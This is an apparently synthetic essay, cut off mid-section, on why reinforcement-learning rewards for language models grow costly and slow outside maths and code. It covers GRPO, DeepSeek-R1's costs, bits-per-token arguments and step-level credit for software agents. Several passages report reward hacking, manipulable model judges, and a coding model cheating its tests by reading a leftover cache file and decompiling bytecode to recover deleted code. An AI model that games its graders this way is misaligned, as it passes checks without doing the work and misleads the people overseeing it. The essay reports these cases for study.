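# The cost and delay of reward signals as reinforcement learning moves into real-world domains

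## How a reward signal is produced and what it costs

In reinforcement learning, a system attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the system so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. The classical form of the method takes the score as given. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, that is often a natural assumption in games, where wins, losses and the game's own points supply the score, but outside games somebody has to produce it.

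For language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, developers have mostly produced the reward signal in two ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare outputs, and a second model learns to predict their preferences and does the scoring. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program does the scoring. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines this as training against signals that a computer can check automatically, such as unit tests for code or an exact match for a maths answer. These scores arrive fast and cost almost nothing. A laboratory result takes days or weeks, and it may take years to find out whether a business plan or a medical treatment worked. How far the same method can be extended to such work is an open question.

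A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, from the prompt to the final result. The reward signal is the score the attempt receives, and the grader is whatever assigns that score, which can be a program, a person, another model or a measuring instrument.

### One competition problem, sixteen attempts

The Chinese company DeepSeek described its training method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which includes this problem among its examples. For n positive numbers a₁, …, aₙ that add up to 17, let Sₙ be the smallest possible value of the sum of √((2k−1)² + aₖ²), with k running from 1 to n. The task is to find the only n for which Sₙ is a whole number.

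Each square root is the length of a sloping line that goes aₖ across and 2k−1 up. Laid end to end, the lines make a path that goes 17 across and 1 + 3 + 5 + … + (2n−1) = n² up. The shortest such path is straight, so Sₙ = √(n⁴ + 17²). If that equals a whole number m, then (m − n²)(m + n²) = 289. The only factors of 289 that work are 1 and 289, so n² = 144 and n = 12.

The grader needs none of this. It holds the number 12 and compares.

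In training DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version that learned by reinforcement alone, DeepSeek sampled 16 rollouts for each question. Each was a long stretch of reasoning, at first up to 32,768 tokens (word fragments) and later up to twice that, with the final answer in a fixed place where a program could find it. A match with the reference answer earned 1 and anything else 0, with a smaller matter of a second reward for keeping to the format. Then came the comparison that gives the method its name, group relative policy optimisation or GRPO, which DeepSeek had introduced a year earlier in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Each rollout's score rᵢ becomes an "advantage":

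Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Suppose 4 of the 16 rollouts end in 12. The group's mean is 0.25 and its standard deviation 0.43, so each correct rollout gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update then adjusts the model's weights to make the tokens in the correct rollouts somewhat more probable and those in the wrong ones somewhat less. A correct rollout has a larger effect on the update when successes are rare. If only one rollout had succeeded, its advantage would have been +3.87 and that of each failure −0.26.

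Using the group average takes fewer computing resources than older methods, which trained a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to predict how well an attempt would score, and then compared each attempt's score with the prediction. GRPO drops that network and compares each attempt with the others at the same question. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 attempts per question.

This kind of scoring gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, so the sound steps in a failed attempt lose probability along with the mistakes. A single update also usually changes the model only a little. Researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University calculated in *DAPO* (2025) that, under the usual cap on updates, a token with a probability of 1% can rise to at most about 1.2% in one update. The loop therefore has to run many times, with new rollouts and scores each time. Over 10,400 updates,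 R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school pupils, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

### Groups that teach nothing

If all sixteen rollouts are right, or all sixteen are wrong, each score equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The rollouts have used compute, but their scores provide no signal for updating the weights, even though the grading is correct.

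How often this happens depends on the pass rate, the share of the model's attempts at a task that succeed. With pass rate p and N independent rollouts, Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, give the chance of a mixed group, one with at least one success and one failure, as 1 − pᴺ − (1 − p)ᴺ. Putting numbers into the formula gives this:

| Pass rate | 8 rollouts | 16 rollouts | 64 rollouts |
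|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 8% | 15% | 47% |
| 50% | 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 10% | 57% | 81% | over 99% |
| 2% | 15% | 28% | 73% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 2% | 6% |

At the bottom of the table, the pᴺ term is close to zero, so each figure is effectively the chance of at least one success. With 64 rollouts per group, a problem that the model solves one time in fifty gives a learning signal in about 73% of groups, while one that it solves one time in a thousand does so in about 6%. Raising the harder problem to 73% would take roughly 1,300 rollouts per group, and Plyusov and colleagues note that the compute required grows in proportion to group size.

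Identical scores within a group can be common. *EP-GRPO* (2026) examined the logs of an ordinary GRPO run on MATH, a standard collection of competition problems, with groups of eight. Of 16,882 training steps, 58.77% produced identical scores throughout the group, wasting more than 46 million tokens. The share rose from 53.6% early in training to 61.8% late. *DAPO* describes part of the reason: as the model improves, there are more questions that it always gets right. The *EP-GRPO* figures come from one run on one dataset, so they don't establish a general rate.

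The usual remedy, also from *DAPO*, is to sample more questions than the batch needs, discard the groups with uniform rewards and continue until the batch is full. Adding this step to the rest of the recipe raised the trained model's AIME score from 42 to 50. The ByteDance and Tsinghua team argue that the extra sampling need not slow training, because a few very long rollouts usually set the pace anyway, and in their experiment the model reached the same performance sooner. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that every discarded rollout must still be run to the end before it is known to be useless, and proposes estimating each question's difficulty beforehand. Both arguments can hold, since the first is about training time and the second about total computation. The difference matters when each rollout costs real money, because discarded rollouts then add to the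 bill even if they don't slow training.

*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) raises a different objection. With a fixed group size, it argues, the filter throws out the very questions at the edge of the model's ability, and training drifts towards problems of middling difficulty. It proposes spending more rollouts on the hard questions, which is sensible where rollouts are cheap.

### The four parts of the price

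The cost of a reward signal is easy to underestimate if one considers only the grading step. Making a task gradable has a one-time set-up cost, and running and grading each rollout adds a cost per score. The signal also has a delay, between the end of the model's work and the arrival of its score, and an error, the gap between the score and what it was meant to measure.

Setting up the problem above meant writing a question with one definite answer and recording that answer, which takes more work than one might think. *DAPO* collected problems from the web and from competition sites, partly by hand, and found that answers came as fractions, roots and formulas, which programs parse badly. It therefore had a language model rewrite questions to make every answer a whole number. Where the original answer had the form (a + √b)/c, the new question asked for a + b + c. The final set had 17,000 problems.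 DeepSeek faced a worse difficulty with programming contests, because the contest sites keep their test cases private. It collected 7,655 problems, had a model write programs that generated candidate tests, discarded the tests that known correct solutions failed, and kept those that caught known wrong ones. It left out mathematical proofs because it judged their correctness too hard to determine.

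DeepSeek's own figures allow an estimate of the cost per score. Training R1-Zero took 512 graphics processors about 198 hours, which the company prices at \$202,000, assuming \$2 per processor-hour. The training consisted of 10,400 updates of 512 rollouts each, or 5.3 million rollouts, so each cost just under four cents. This covers generating the text, grading it and updating the weights, but not the base model, staff or data preparation. Grading a math answer only requires comparing it with the correct one, so almost all of the four cents probably went to generating the attempt and updating the weights. At the same price per rollout, the group of 64 in the table costs about \$2.40, and the 1,300 rollouts that the thousand-to-one problem would need cost about \$49.

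Waiting time adds up differently from money, as the same run shows. DeepSeek generated 8,192 rollouts at a time and spread them over 16 updates, so the run took about 650 rounds of generating, scoring and updating, at about 18 minutes each. If each round had waited one day for its scores, the waiting alone would have added 21 months. A two-week wait would have added 25 years. More processors don't help much, because they can grade all the rollouts in a round at once, but the next round should come from the model as updated in the last one. *DeepSeekMath* compared two ways of training a small model, one using answers sampled once from the starting model and the other using answers sampled afresh from the current model (on-policy training). The two did about equally well at first, but on-policy training then did clearly better.

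DeepSeek ran into a mild form of this problem. Its grading programs for code and mathematics were slow, so it ran them alongside the other stages to avoid waiting for them. This was not enough for software engineering, where testing a change to a real code base takes longer, and the company reported in early 2025 that long evaluation times had kept it from applying reinforcement learning there on a large scale. The benchmark scores are consistent with this explanation. Between DeepSeek-V3 and the later DeepSeek-R1, the rating on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, rose from 1,134 to 2,029, while the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench Verified, a set of repairs to real software, rose only from 42.0% to 49.2%. DeepSeek also mentions a shortage of training data for engineering tasks, so the slow tests may not be the whole explanation.

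Rewards can be wrong even when there is an answer key. The first *DAPO* runs penalized every rollout that hit the length limit, including those whose reasoning was sound. Leaving those rollouts out of the update raised the AIME score from 30 to 36 without changing what the model was learning to do. When people do the grading, some error is unavoidable. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) argues formally that if qualified annotators disagree about an answer, its reward depends on who grades it, and no checker that always returns the same verdict can agree with all of them. Tu and colleagues report that trivial changes, such as reordering the options or moving the instructions, can shift the verdicts of language-model judges by as much as the improvements researchers claim, and that models can manipulate these judges. They also find that several well-known gains from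 verifiable rewards shrink or vanish when the trained and untrained models get the same number of attempts at each question. In their view the method still works, but its gains are smaller than the headline results, even in the domain where scores are best.

### Proxies, and what happens when a model optimises one

When the outcome that matters is too expensive or too slow to measure, developers use a proxy reward, a substitute score that is cheaper or faster to get. Examples include the score from a model trained to predict human preferences, and this week's sales when the goal is a sound business.

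A proxy that predicts well can still fail as a training target. Liu explains in *Reward Learning*, a set of Stanford course notes, that training searches for whatever makes the reward high. This search leads away from the examples used to check the proxy and towards those where it is least reliable. The result is called reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. DeepSeek reports that when it trained with a learned model of helpfulness as the grader, the reward kept climbing while performance on Codeforces problems fell. It responded by confining such rewards to the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage, and it used no learned graders for mathematics and code.

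A proxy can mislead even when the grader has no flaw. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) describes a simulated small business in which a model makes the ordering decisions over 90 days. When the researchers rewarded the model for how well it restocked single items each day, the daily scores rose but the 90-day profit fell. Each daily score may have been accurate about what it covered, but deliveries carried a minimum fee, stock aged over several days, and all the items drew on the same cash, so an order that was good for one item on one day could be bad for the business.

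### Two things called delay

"Delayed reward" has two meanings in the literature. One is episode length, the number of tokens or actions a model produces before it gets a score. The other is waiting time, the clock time between the end of the model's work and the score.

The length of an episode and the wait for its score vary separately. An R1-Zero rollout could run to 65,536 tokens, but its single score came almost immediately after it ended. Episodes in the simulated business are also long, with 90 days of decisions, but those days pass in simulation rather than in real time. By contrast, a proposal for a new diet can be one sentence long, but it takes years to find out whether the diet did people good.

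Long episodes and delayed rewards call for different remedies. In a long episode, the problem is credit assignment, which means finding out which of several thousand steps led to the good or bad result. *DeepSeekMath* tried a grader that scores each step of the reasoning as well as the end. Such a grader doesn't help with the diet, where there is only one step and the evidence doesn't exist yet. A faster proxy would help there, as would a way of learning from scores that arrive after the model has changed. Long episodes also raise the cost of each rollout and, in physical work, take up clock time, which is probably why long episodes and delayed rewards are often treated as one problem.

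### The verifier's law

The best-known attempt to say which tasks reinforcement learning can handle is a short essay by the AI researcher Jason Wei (2025), *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. Wei observes that some tasks are far easier to check than to do. A sudoku, for example, takes time to solve but only moments to check. Other tasks, such as adding two 900-digit numbers, take about as long to check as to do. Some claims take much longer to check than to make. Wei's example is the dietary advice "Eat only bison and broccoli."

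From this he draws what he calls the verifier's law, that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. A task is verifiable, in his sense, to the degree that it has five properties:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes no more than a few seconds.
3. Many solutions can go through the check at the same time.
4. The result of the check follows the real quality of the solution closely, with little noise.
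5. The check can rank solutions by how good they are, and not only pass or fail them.

The second property is waiting time, the third affects the cost per score, and the first and fourth concern error. The fifth concerns how much the model can learn from a single score. The list omits set-up cost, but Wei addresses it elsewhere in the essay, in what may be its most useful point, that people can create asymmetry. Anyone with the answer key can trivially check an answer to a competition problem, and anyone with a good set of tests can quickly check a program, because somebody did the hard part in advance. Without the key, a grader checking the answer "12" would have to confirm that S₁₂ is 145 and that no other n works, which is close to solving the problem.

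"Proportional" in Wei's law is a rule of thumb, since he gives no unit of verifiability and no measurements of training effort. His evidence is that most proposed benchmarks are easy to check and that AI has so far solved them. But he also notes that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular, so the record of solved benchmarks contains few hard-to-check tasks and can't show how much worse training goes on those.

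*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) had language models judge solutions to several kinds of task without an answer key, and compared how accurately they judged with how accurately models solved. The two accuracies rose and fell together, but the tasks split into two clusters. Judging was more accurate relative to solving for sudoku, a class of logic puzzles and two sets of maths problems, including AIME, than for other tasks such as matrix multiplication, where checking a product offers no comparable shortcut. The asymmetry between judging and solving is therefore real and varies by task. This does not establish a law about training, because the experiment measured how well models check solutions and not how well they learn from being checked.

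### The claim about generality

The verifier's law applies to individual tasks. A broader claim about where developers are heading is that **as models train in more general domains, rewards cost more and arrive later.** "General" here refers to the range of tasks and situations a domain covers, not to their difficulty. Running an office is easier for most people than olympiad geometry, but it involves a much wider range of tasks.

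It is plausible that generality itself makes rewards more expensive and slower, but the real causes may be other features that general work often has. Mathematics came first and was cheap to score, and developers now want models to do broader work that is harder to score. Broader work tends to take longer, which makes each rollout more expensive. It more often involves physical action, which can't be sped up, and more often depends on human judges, who must be paid and may disagree. It also more often aims at distant outcomes that nobody can observe early. Any of these features would make rewards expensive or slow in a narrow domain too. To find out whether generality has an effect of its own, one has to look at broad tasks that lack these features and narrow tasks that have them.

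*Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) studies a narrow domain with an expensive reward. The task is to propose changes that will improve a given language model. It runs entirely on computers, and the result is an objective number. But scoring a proposal properly is expensive because the gain can be measured only after training the target model, and reinforcement learning needs thousands of scores. The researchers found this too expensive, so they used a second language model as a proxy to predict the gain from records of earlier experiments.

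BrowseComp, a benchmark that Wei uses as an example, is evidence against the claim. Its questions often send a model through hundreds of websites, and they cover about as wide a range of subjects as the web does. Yet checking a proposed answer is often quick, because one can search directly for whether it meets the conditions in the question. BrowseComp doesn't seem to count as general work, since it asks only for answers that are easy to check, and a full report on the same subjects would seem to be harder to grade. But the report would cover no more subjects than the questions do, so the extra cost would come from its length and the judgement needed to grade it.

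## Long software tasks with one verdict at the end

In software engineering, researchers can study the length of a task separately from the difficulty of grading it. A typical training task gives a model a code repository and a bug report. The model searches and reads files, edits code and runs commands. After tens or hundreds of these actions, it submits a fix, and a set of tests runs once and returns pass or fail.

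Running the final tests takes little time. *SWE-MILE* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) timed 9,600 rollouts of this kind. The model spent 327 seconds per rollout generating text, while the final tests took about nine seconds. Computing also costs little with a small model. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 188 processor-hours for 24,000 rollouts and the updates that followed, or about 1.6 cents per rollout at the \$2 per processor-hour that DeepSeek assumed.

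The waiting time is short and the price is low, but credit assignment is difficult because one verdict covers the whole rollout. A successful rollout may include pointless searches and edits that temporarily broke something, and a failed one may have found the right file and fixed half the bug.

### Bits per token

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the philosopher Toby Ord estimated how little information a single verdict at the end of a task provides. He measures information in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. He compares reinforcement learning with pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict the next token of existing text.

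A model's vocabulary holds 50,000 to 100,000 tokens, so identifying one takes about 16 bits. Once the model has learned how common each token is, only about 11 bits per token are left to learn. Late in pre-training, the model can predict much of what comes next, and Ord estimates that about 3 bits per token remain. As a check, he assumes that OpenAI's GPT-4 has about 10¹² parameters, which together can store 3 × 10¹³ bits. Dividing that capacity by roughly 10¹³ training tokens also gives 3 bits per token.

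A pass-or-fail result gives at most one bit of information for the whole rollout. The reasoning models of early 2025 wrote more than 10,000 tokens per problem, so they received less than 0.0001 bits per token. For long agent tasks, where a model acts through tools over many steps, Ord guesses about a million output tokens, or less than a millionth of a bit per token. Pre-training provides about 30,000 times as much information per token as the reasoning problems and three million times as much as the agent tasks. Ord also cites Steve Newman's point that a model training to manage month-long projects would get only one bit of feedback each month.

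Even one bit is the best case. If a model passes with probability p, the average information in the result is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

At a pass rate of 1%, a success would be a surprise worth 6.6 bits, but it happens once in a hundred attempts. Each of the other ninety-nine confirms what was already nearly certain and is worth about 0.014 bits. The average is 0.08. Pre-training works differently, because the model sees the right answer every time, and an answer to which it gave a probability of 1% is worth the full 6.6 bits. For a question whose answer is a single token, the two compare as follows:

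| Probability of the right answer | Bits from pass or fail | Bits from seeing the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 10.0 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 6.6 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 99% | 0.08 | 0.01 |

The effects of long episodes and low pass rates multiply. A million-token task that the model solves one time in a hundred yields one bit per 12 million tokens. If each tenfold rise in the pass rate takes about the same amount of computing, as the usual scaling trends suggest, then a model that starts from one success in 100,000 spends most of its training at pass rates where each result provides almost no information. Results also provide little information when the model nearly always succeeds. Ord points out that many practical uses need a success rate above 99%, and training for that reliability means training on tasks the model nearly always gets right.

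Ord notes that his numbers are upper limits, and that a model may learn less than the limit from either kind of training. A reward with intermediate levels could carry more than one bit, though he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful ones. The bits also differ in value, since knowing whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always useful, unlike knowing the exact wording of a hasty online comment. He still thinks a gap of this size probably has practical effects, and he guesses that the main one is a loss of breadth. Pre-training on all kinds of human writing improved models at thousands of things developers weren't aiming at, whereas he suspects reinforcement learning will mainly improve what developers choose to train.

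### How far the tasks have lengthened

Ord's example of a long task was one that takes a person about an hour and a half, which OpenAI's o3 model could complete in half of its attempts in 2025. That figure comes from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. To estimate it, METR has AI agents attempt over a hundred tasks, mostly in software, fits a curve of success against human working time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

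METR added Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and, after correcting its method in March, estimated the model's time horizon at about 12 hours, eight times Ord's figure. In May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that its current tasks can't measure horizons reliably beyond 16 hours. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* estimates that horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It forecasts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of spending on compute.

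A time horizon measures task difficulty, not episode length. METR explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions. Nobody has shown that token use grows in proportion to human working time. If it did, Ord's figure of one million tokens would become eight million at 12 hours.

METR's data also complicate the idea of a 50% "sweet spot" for training. On tasks near GPT-5's horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A set of tasks with an average pass rate of 50% can therefore include many on which every rollout in a group gets the same score, so the model learns nothing from them.

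### Why so few bits can be enough

This kind of training works, often within tens to thousands of updates, despite providing so few bits of feedback. The 5.3 million rollouts behind DeepSeek-R1-Zero produced at most 5.3 million bits of correctness, or about 670 kilobytes, and that was enough for its large gain on the AIME competition. Li and colleagues used even less feedback for software tasks, training a 14-billion-parameter model on 24,000 rollouts, or three kilobytes of passes and fails. The model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of repairs to real software, rose from about 23% to 36.4%.

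One explanation is that the few bits in a test result bear directly on the task. Most of what a model learns from predicting text is unrelated to finishing a repair, and the resulting adjustments act as noise for that task. In Li and colleagues' comparison, the same 14-billion-parameter model reached 36.4% with reinforcement learning on its own passes and fails, but 28.1% by imitating recorded rollouts, even though imitation provides a signal at every token. If the number of bits alone determined how much a model learns, imitation should have done better, although the comparison did not equalise the amount of training.

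This defence is less convincing for weak models. A few thousand bits can make a model do reliably what it already does sometimes, which may take only a small change in its weights, but they can't teach it a language or a skill at which no rollout ever succeeds. DeepSeek's early experiments fit this. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that reinforcement learning on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters consistently failed to give meaningful gains on AIME, and that substantial gains came only with models of 32 billion parameters and up. Size was probably not the whole reason, because a 7-billion-parameter model that specialised in mathematics did benefit, reaching 22.3% where a conventionally trained model of the same family scored 7.9%. The important factor seems to be how often the model succeeds before reinforcement learning begins. Developers therefore often add an earlier stage called mid-training,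 in which the model learns to predict text that resembles the target work.

The defence and Ord's argument overlap more than they seem to. Both imply that reinforcement learning will sharpen a narrow set of skills, and Ord had already allowed that some bits of information are worth more than others. The defence is convincing for tasks the model already passes fairly often, but it doesn't reduce the compute needed for a million-token rollout.

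A fixed disadvantage would also be less serious than a growing one. If every bit of information took a million times more computation than in pre-training, progress would require more computation from the start but need not slow down faster. It would slow down faster if rollouts lengthened as training went on. If their length grows in proportion to the number of updates, roughly as R1-Zero's did, total computation grows with the square of the number of updates, so a hundred times the computation allows only ten times as many updates.

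### Partial credit from the tests

*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents for long tasks, describes identifying which steps deserve credit as the field's central technical problem in training. In software, the most direct way to identify them is to look at the results of individual tests. A repair that passes three of four target tests is closer to done than one that passes none, and the tests can be run before the task ends.

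Cui and colleagues built their method on this. Each training task comes with tests that fail because of the bug and should pass once the model has fixed it, and with tests that pass already and should go on passing. Whenever the model changes the code, a second copy of the repository repeats the change and runs the tests. The state of the repository then gets a value:

V = p − 0.1 · [b > 0] − 0.5 · b

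Here p is the share of initially failing tests that now pass, and b is the share of initially passing tests that now fail. The middle term subtracts 0.1 if any initially passing test now fails. The reward for an action is 0.2 times the change it makes in V.

Suppose 4 tests are failing and 100 are passing. The model's first edit fixes two of the failing tests and breaks one of the passing ones, so V rises from 0 to 0.5 − 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.395, and the edit receives a reward of 0.079. The next edit fixes the other two and repairs the one that broke, which raises V to 1 and brings a reward of 0.121. The model gets no direct benefit from breaking a test on purpose and then repairing it, because the loss cancels the gain.

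An action that only finds the right file changes no test result, so the method gives it some of the credit from later actions. An action just before the first edit gets 0.2 × (0.9 × 0.079 + 0.81 × 0.121), or about 0.034. The method also gives a small bonus for finding and opening the relevant files. It adds these amounts to the usual advantage from the final result, which can be as large as 1 in either direction and so still outweighs them.

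Cui and colleagues trained one model in several ways on 1,952 repair tasks. They tested it on SWE-bench Verified and on SWE-bench Pro, another set of repairs, on which current models score lower:

| Training | Verified | Pro | Turns per rollout (Verified) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 53.6% | 30.8% | 80 |
| GRPO, final result only | 58.2% | 33.9% | 114 |
| SWE-MILE | 63.8% | 39.3% | 82 |
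| SWE-MILE without credit from tests | 60.7% | 35.8% | 96 |
| SWE-MILE without the file bonus | 62.0% | 38.0% | 87 |
| SWE-MILE without passing credit back | 61.4% | 38.3% | 94 |

Step credit roughly doubled the gain over the base model on Verified, and more of that gain came from the tests than from the file bonus. Training on the final result alone made the model take many more turns, which step credit avoided. The method also helped with writing whole programs from a description. On NL2Repo-Bench, which tests this, the score rose from 25.7 to 28.0 with GRPO and to 33.1 with SWE-MILE.

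The extra testing added almost no time. Each rollout needed about four additional test runs of seven seconds each, but these ran while the model was writing its next action, so they lengthened a rollout of more than five minutes by only two seconds. The delay stays this short only if the tests finish in seconds. The file bonus also takes work to set up, since it requires a list of the files that a correct repair touches, which usually means that somebody has already made the repair. Performance fell when Cui and colleagues gave step credit too much weight.

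These experiments used models well below the frontier. Cui and colleagues' comparison lists Claude Opus 5 at 96.0% on Verified. It is an open question how much a model that strong would gain from step credit.

### Predicting the result before it arrives

Many tasks have no tests that can run halfway through. The classical remedy is a value function, a model that predicts the final score of an unfinished rollout. If an action raises the predicted chance of success from 30% to 60%, it gets a credit of +0.3. Training can also stop a rollout early when its predicted score is very low, which saves the compute needed to finish it.

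In the late 2010s, when researchers mostly trained agents on games, a method called RUDDER applied a related idea to rewards that came long after the actions responsible. It trained a network to predict an episode's total reward from the sequence of events so far, then rewarded each step by how much it changed the prediction. These changes add up to the predicted total, so the method moves reward to earlier steps without adding any. Cui and colleagues pass credit back similarly, but use a fixed formula instead of a learned predictor.

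*GraphHCA* (2026) notes that training a predictor at the scale of a language model is expensive, and particularly hard when rewards are rare, which is when it would help most. DeepSeek ran into this difficulty when it tried the kind of guided search that had worked for AlphaGo, the Go-playing program. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, text branches into far more possibilities than a chess game, and limiting the branches left the search stuck on mediocre answers. The search also depended on a value model, which DeepSeek found hard to train well enough for the system to keep improving.

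Several recent methods use the rollouts themselves instead of a separate predictor. If eight rollouts of one task pass through the same situation and the model acts differently in each, the later results show which action was better. *GraphHCA* credits each step with the change in the logarithm of the model's chance of success from one situation to the next. A step that raises the chance from 20% to 40% gets log 2, about 0.69, and a step that lowers it back to 20% gets −0.69.

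Comparing actions taken from matching states suits small simulated worlds, where the same situations recur, but code repositories rarely return to an identical state. When Cui and colleagues tried GiGPO, which groups actions this way, it scored 58.4% on Verified, against 58.2% for plain GRPO. A refinement that links states into a graph reached 59.9%.

The final result is also a noisy measure of any single step, because a good action can be followed by a mistake twenty steps later that makes the task fail. *AdaStep* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore scales each step's credit by an estimate of how much of the variation in results comes from the action itself rather than from what happened afterwards. Where later events dominate, it uses the score of the whole rollout instead. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also mixes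 step-level and whole-rollout credit, with a weight that depends on how improbable the model's response was. Both papers report better results than earlier methods, but on small simulated environments such as WebShop, an imitation online shop. Cui and colleagues' results with GiGPO suggest that such gains may not carry over to real repositories.

### Grading the steps

Process rewards score each intermediate step according to whether a grader judges it sound. *DeepSeek-R1* gives three reasons why DeepSeek found them hard to use. First, defining a step is difficult in general reasoning. Second, checking whether a step is correct is difficult because models judge unreliably and people are too slow and expensive for the volume. Third, a learned grader invites reward hacking, and retraining it takes more computation and complicates training. DeepSeek found such graders useful for choosing among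 finished answers, but in training their benefit was limited compared with the extra computation. It added that its failures did not prove the approach unworkable.

The first two reasons matter less for software agents, because a command or an edit is a natural unit and tests can often show whether it helped. The third still applies to a learned grader. Even so, two groups have independently measured a modest gain from SWE-TRACE, in which a language model scores rollouts against a rubric written for the task. SWE-TRACE scored 2.3 points above GRPO on Verified in Cui and colleagues' experiments and 2.7 points above it in Li and colleagues', where it used 24% more processor time.

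The model can also grade its own steps. In *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), the model reconsiders each step once the outcome is known. *Self-Credit* (2026) uses the summaries that a model writes when its history grows too long to keep in full. The model cites the turns that mattered, training compares the cited actions in successful and failed rollouts of the same task, and the cited turns get more of the credit. The method outperformed the strongest earlier ones on difficult search and research tasks. These tasks have no test suite to run halfway through, so this approach may matter more there than in software.

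Commercial developers face the same problem on a larger scale. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, a May 2026 post from the maker of an AI code editor, describes rollouts of hundreds of thousands of tokens. In its example, the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, gets an error message and carries on. One such error among hundreds of calls hardly affects the final reward, so training on that reward does little to correct it.

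To correct this, Cursor goes back to the faulty turn and inserts a hint, such as a list of the available tools. With the hint in its context, the model gives the wrong call a lower probability and a valid one a higher probability. Cursor then trains the model towards those probabilities without the hint, for that turn only. A hint provides far more information than a pass or a fail because it shows what the model should have done. But someone or something has to notice the mistake and write the hint, and Cursor has not published a comparison with and without the method.

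### Replaying a single decision

Li and colleagues test directly whether a decision in a software task mattered by going back and making a different one, which is possible because a computer can restore a repository to an earlier state. From each rollout, their method picks up to four decisions where the model was uncertain, preferring those that changed something. It restores the repository to its state before each decision, has the model choose a different action, and lets it continue to the end. The credit for the original decision is the original result minus the new one. A decision gets +1 if the original rollout passed and the replay failed, and 0 if both passed.

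With the 14-billion-parameter model and the same number of ordinary rollouts, replay scored 41.7% on Verified, compared with 36.4% for GRPO. But replay used 321 processor-hours and GRPO used 188, so part of the gain could have come from the extra computation. To check, Li and colleagues ran GRPO for as long as the replay method. GRPO completed 37,824 rollouts instead of 24,000, but its score rose to only 36.7%.

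A smaller experiment with equal processor time tested whether the benefit came merely from finding better rollouts. GRPO scored 33.3%. Using the replays to swap in a better rollout when one turned up gave 34.4%, while using them to assign credit gave 36.2%, so identifying which decision mattered helped more than having a better example to learn from.

The method's advantage depends on replay being accurate and using little of the budget. When Li and colleagues counted restoring and replaying as using twice as much of a fixed budget as it actually did, the method's score fell from 36.2% to 34.8%. At four times as much, the score fell to 33.2%, just below GRPO's 33.4%, though this test used a single training run. They had also removed every task that gave inconsistent results when repeated. Work that involves customers, patients or chemicals cannot be returned to an earlier state this way.

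### Keeping the tasks at the right difficulty

None of these methods helps if the model always fails or always succeeds. The remaining remedy is to order the tasks, starting with those the model can sometimes do and moving to harder ones as it improves. Self-play has long done this in games. The opponent is a copy of the learner, so the chance of winning stays near 50%, where the result is most informative.

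Software tasks have no opponent, so developers have to keep supplying harder ones. Cursor reports that its model came to solve most of its training problems, so the company selected and created harder ones as the run went on. It used 25 times as many artificial tasks as for the previous version. One way to make such a task is to have a model delete a feature from a working program that has many tests, leaving the rest intact. The model being trained then has to write the feature again, and the existing tests check the result. Nobody has to write new tests, which reduces the set-up work considerably.

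The method also gave the model new ways to cheat. In one case, the model found a leftover cache file from a type-checking tool and worked out its format to recover the signature of a deleted function. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct an interface. Cursor caught both with automated monitoring.

Tests can mislead even when an agent doesn't cheat, because they cover only what their writers thought to check. In follow-up work, METR found that AI agents perform substantially worse when their work is scored as a whole rather than only on whether it passes an automatic check.

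## Office and coding tasks in purpose-built simulations

Code repositories usually come with tests written by their programmers, but spreadsheets and customer databases don't, and few companies would let a half-trained model practise on their real records. Before training can start, a developer has to copy the software, fill the copy with believable data, devise tasks and write a grader for each one. Thousands of rollouts can then run in parallel, and the score usually arrives moments after the work ends. These tasks differ from competition problems mainly in how much the developer has to spend beforehand.

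AI developers buy much of this work from suppliers who rarely publish their prices. The fullest public account comes from Barber and Denain, who in early 2026 interviewed 18 people at environment-building startups and AI developers for Epoch AI, a research institute.

### One spreadsheet task

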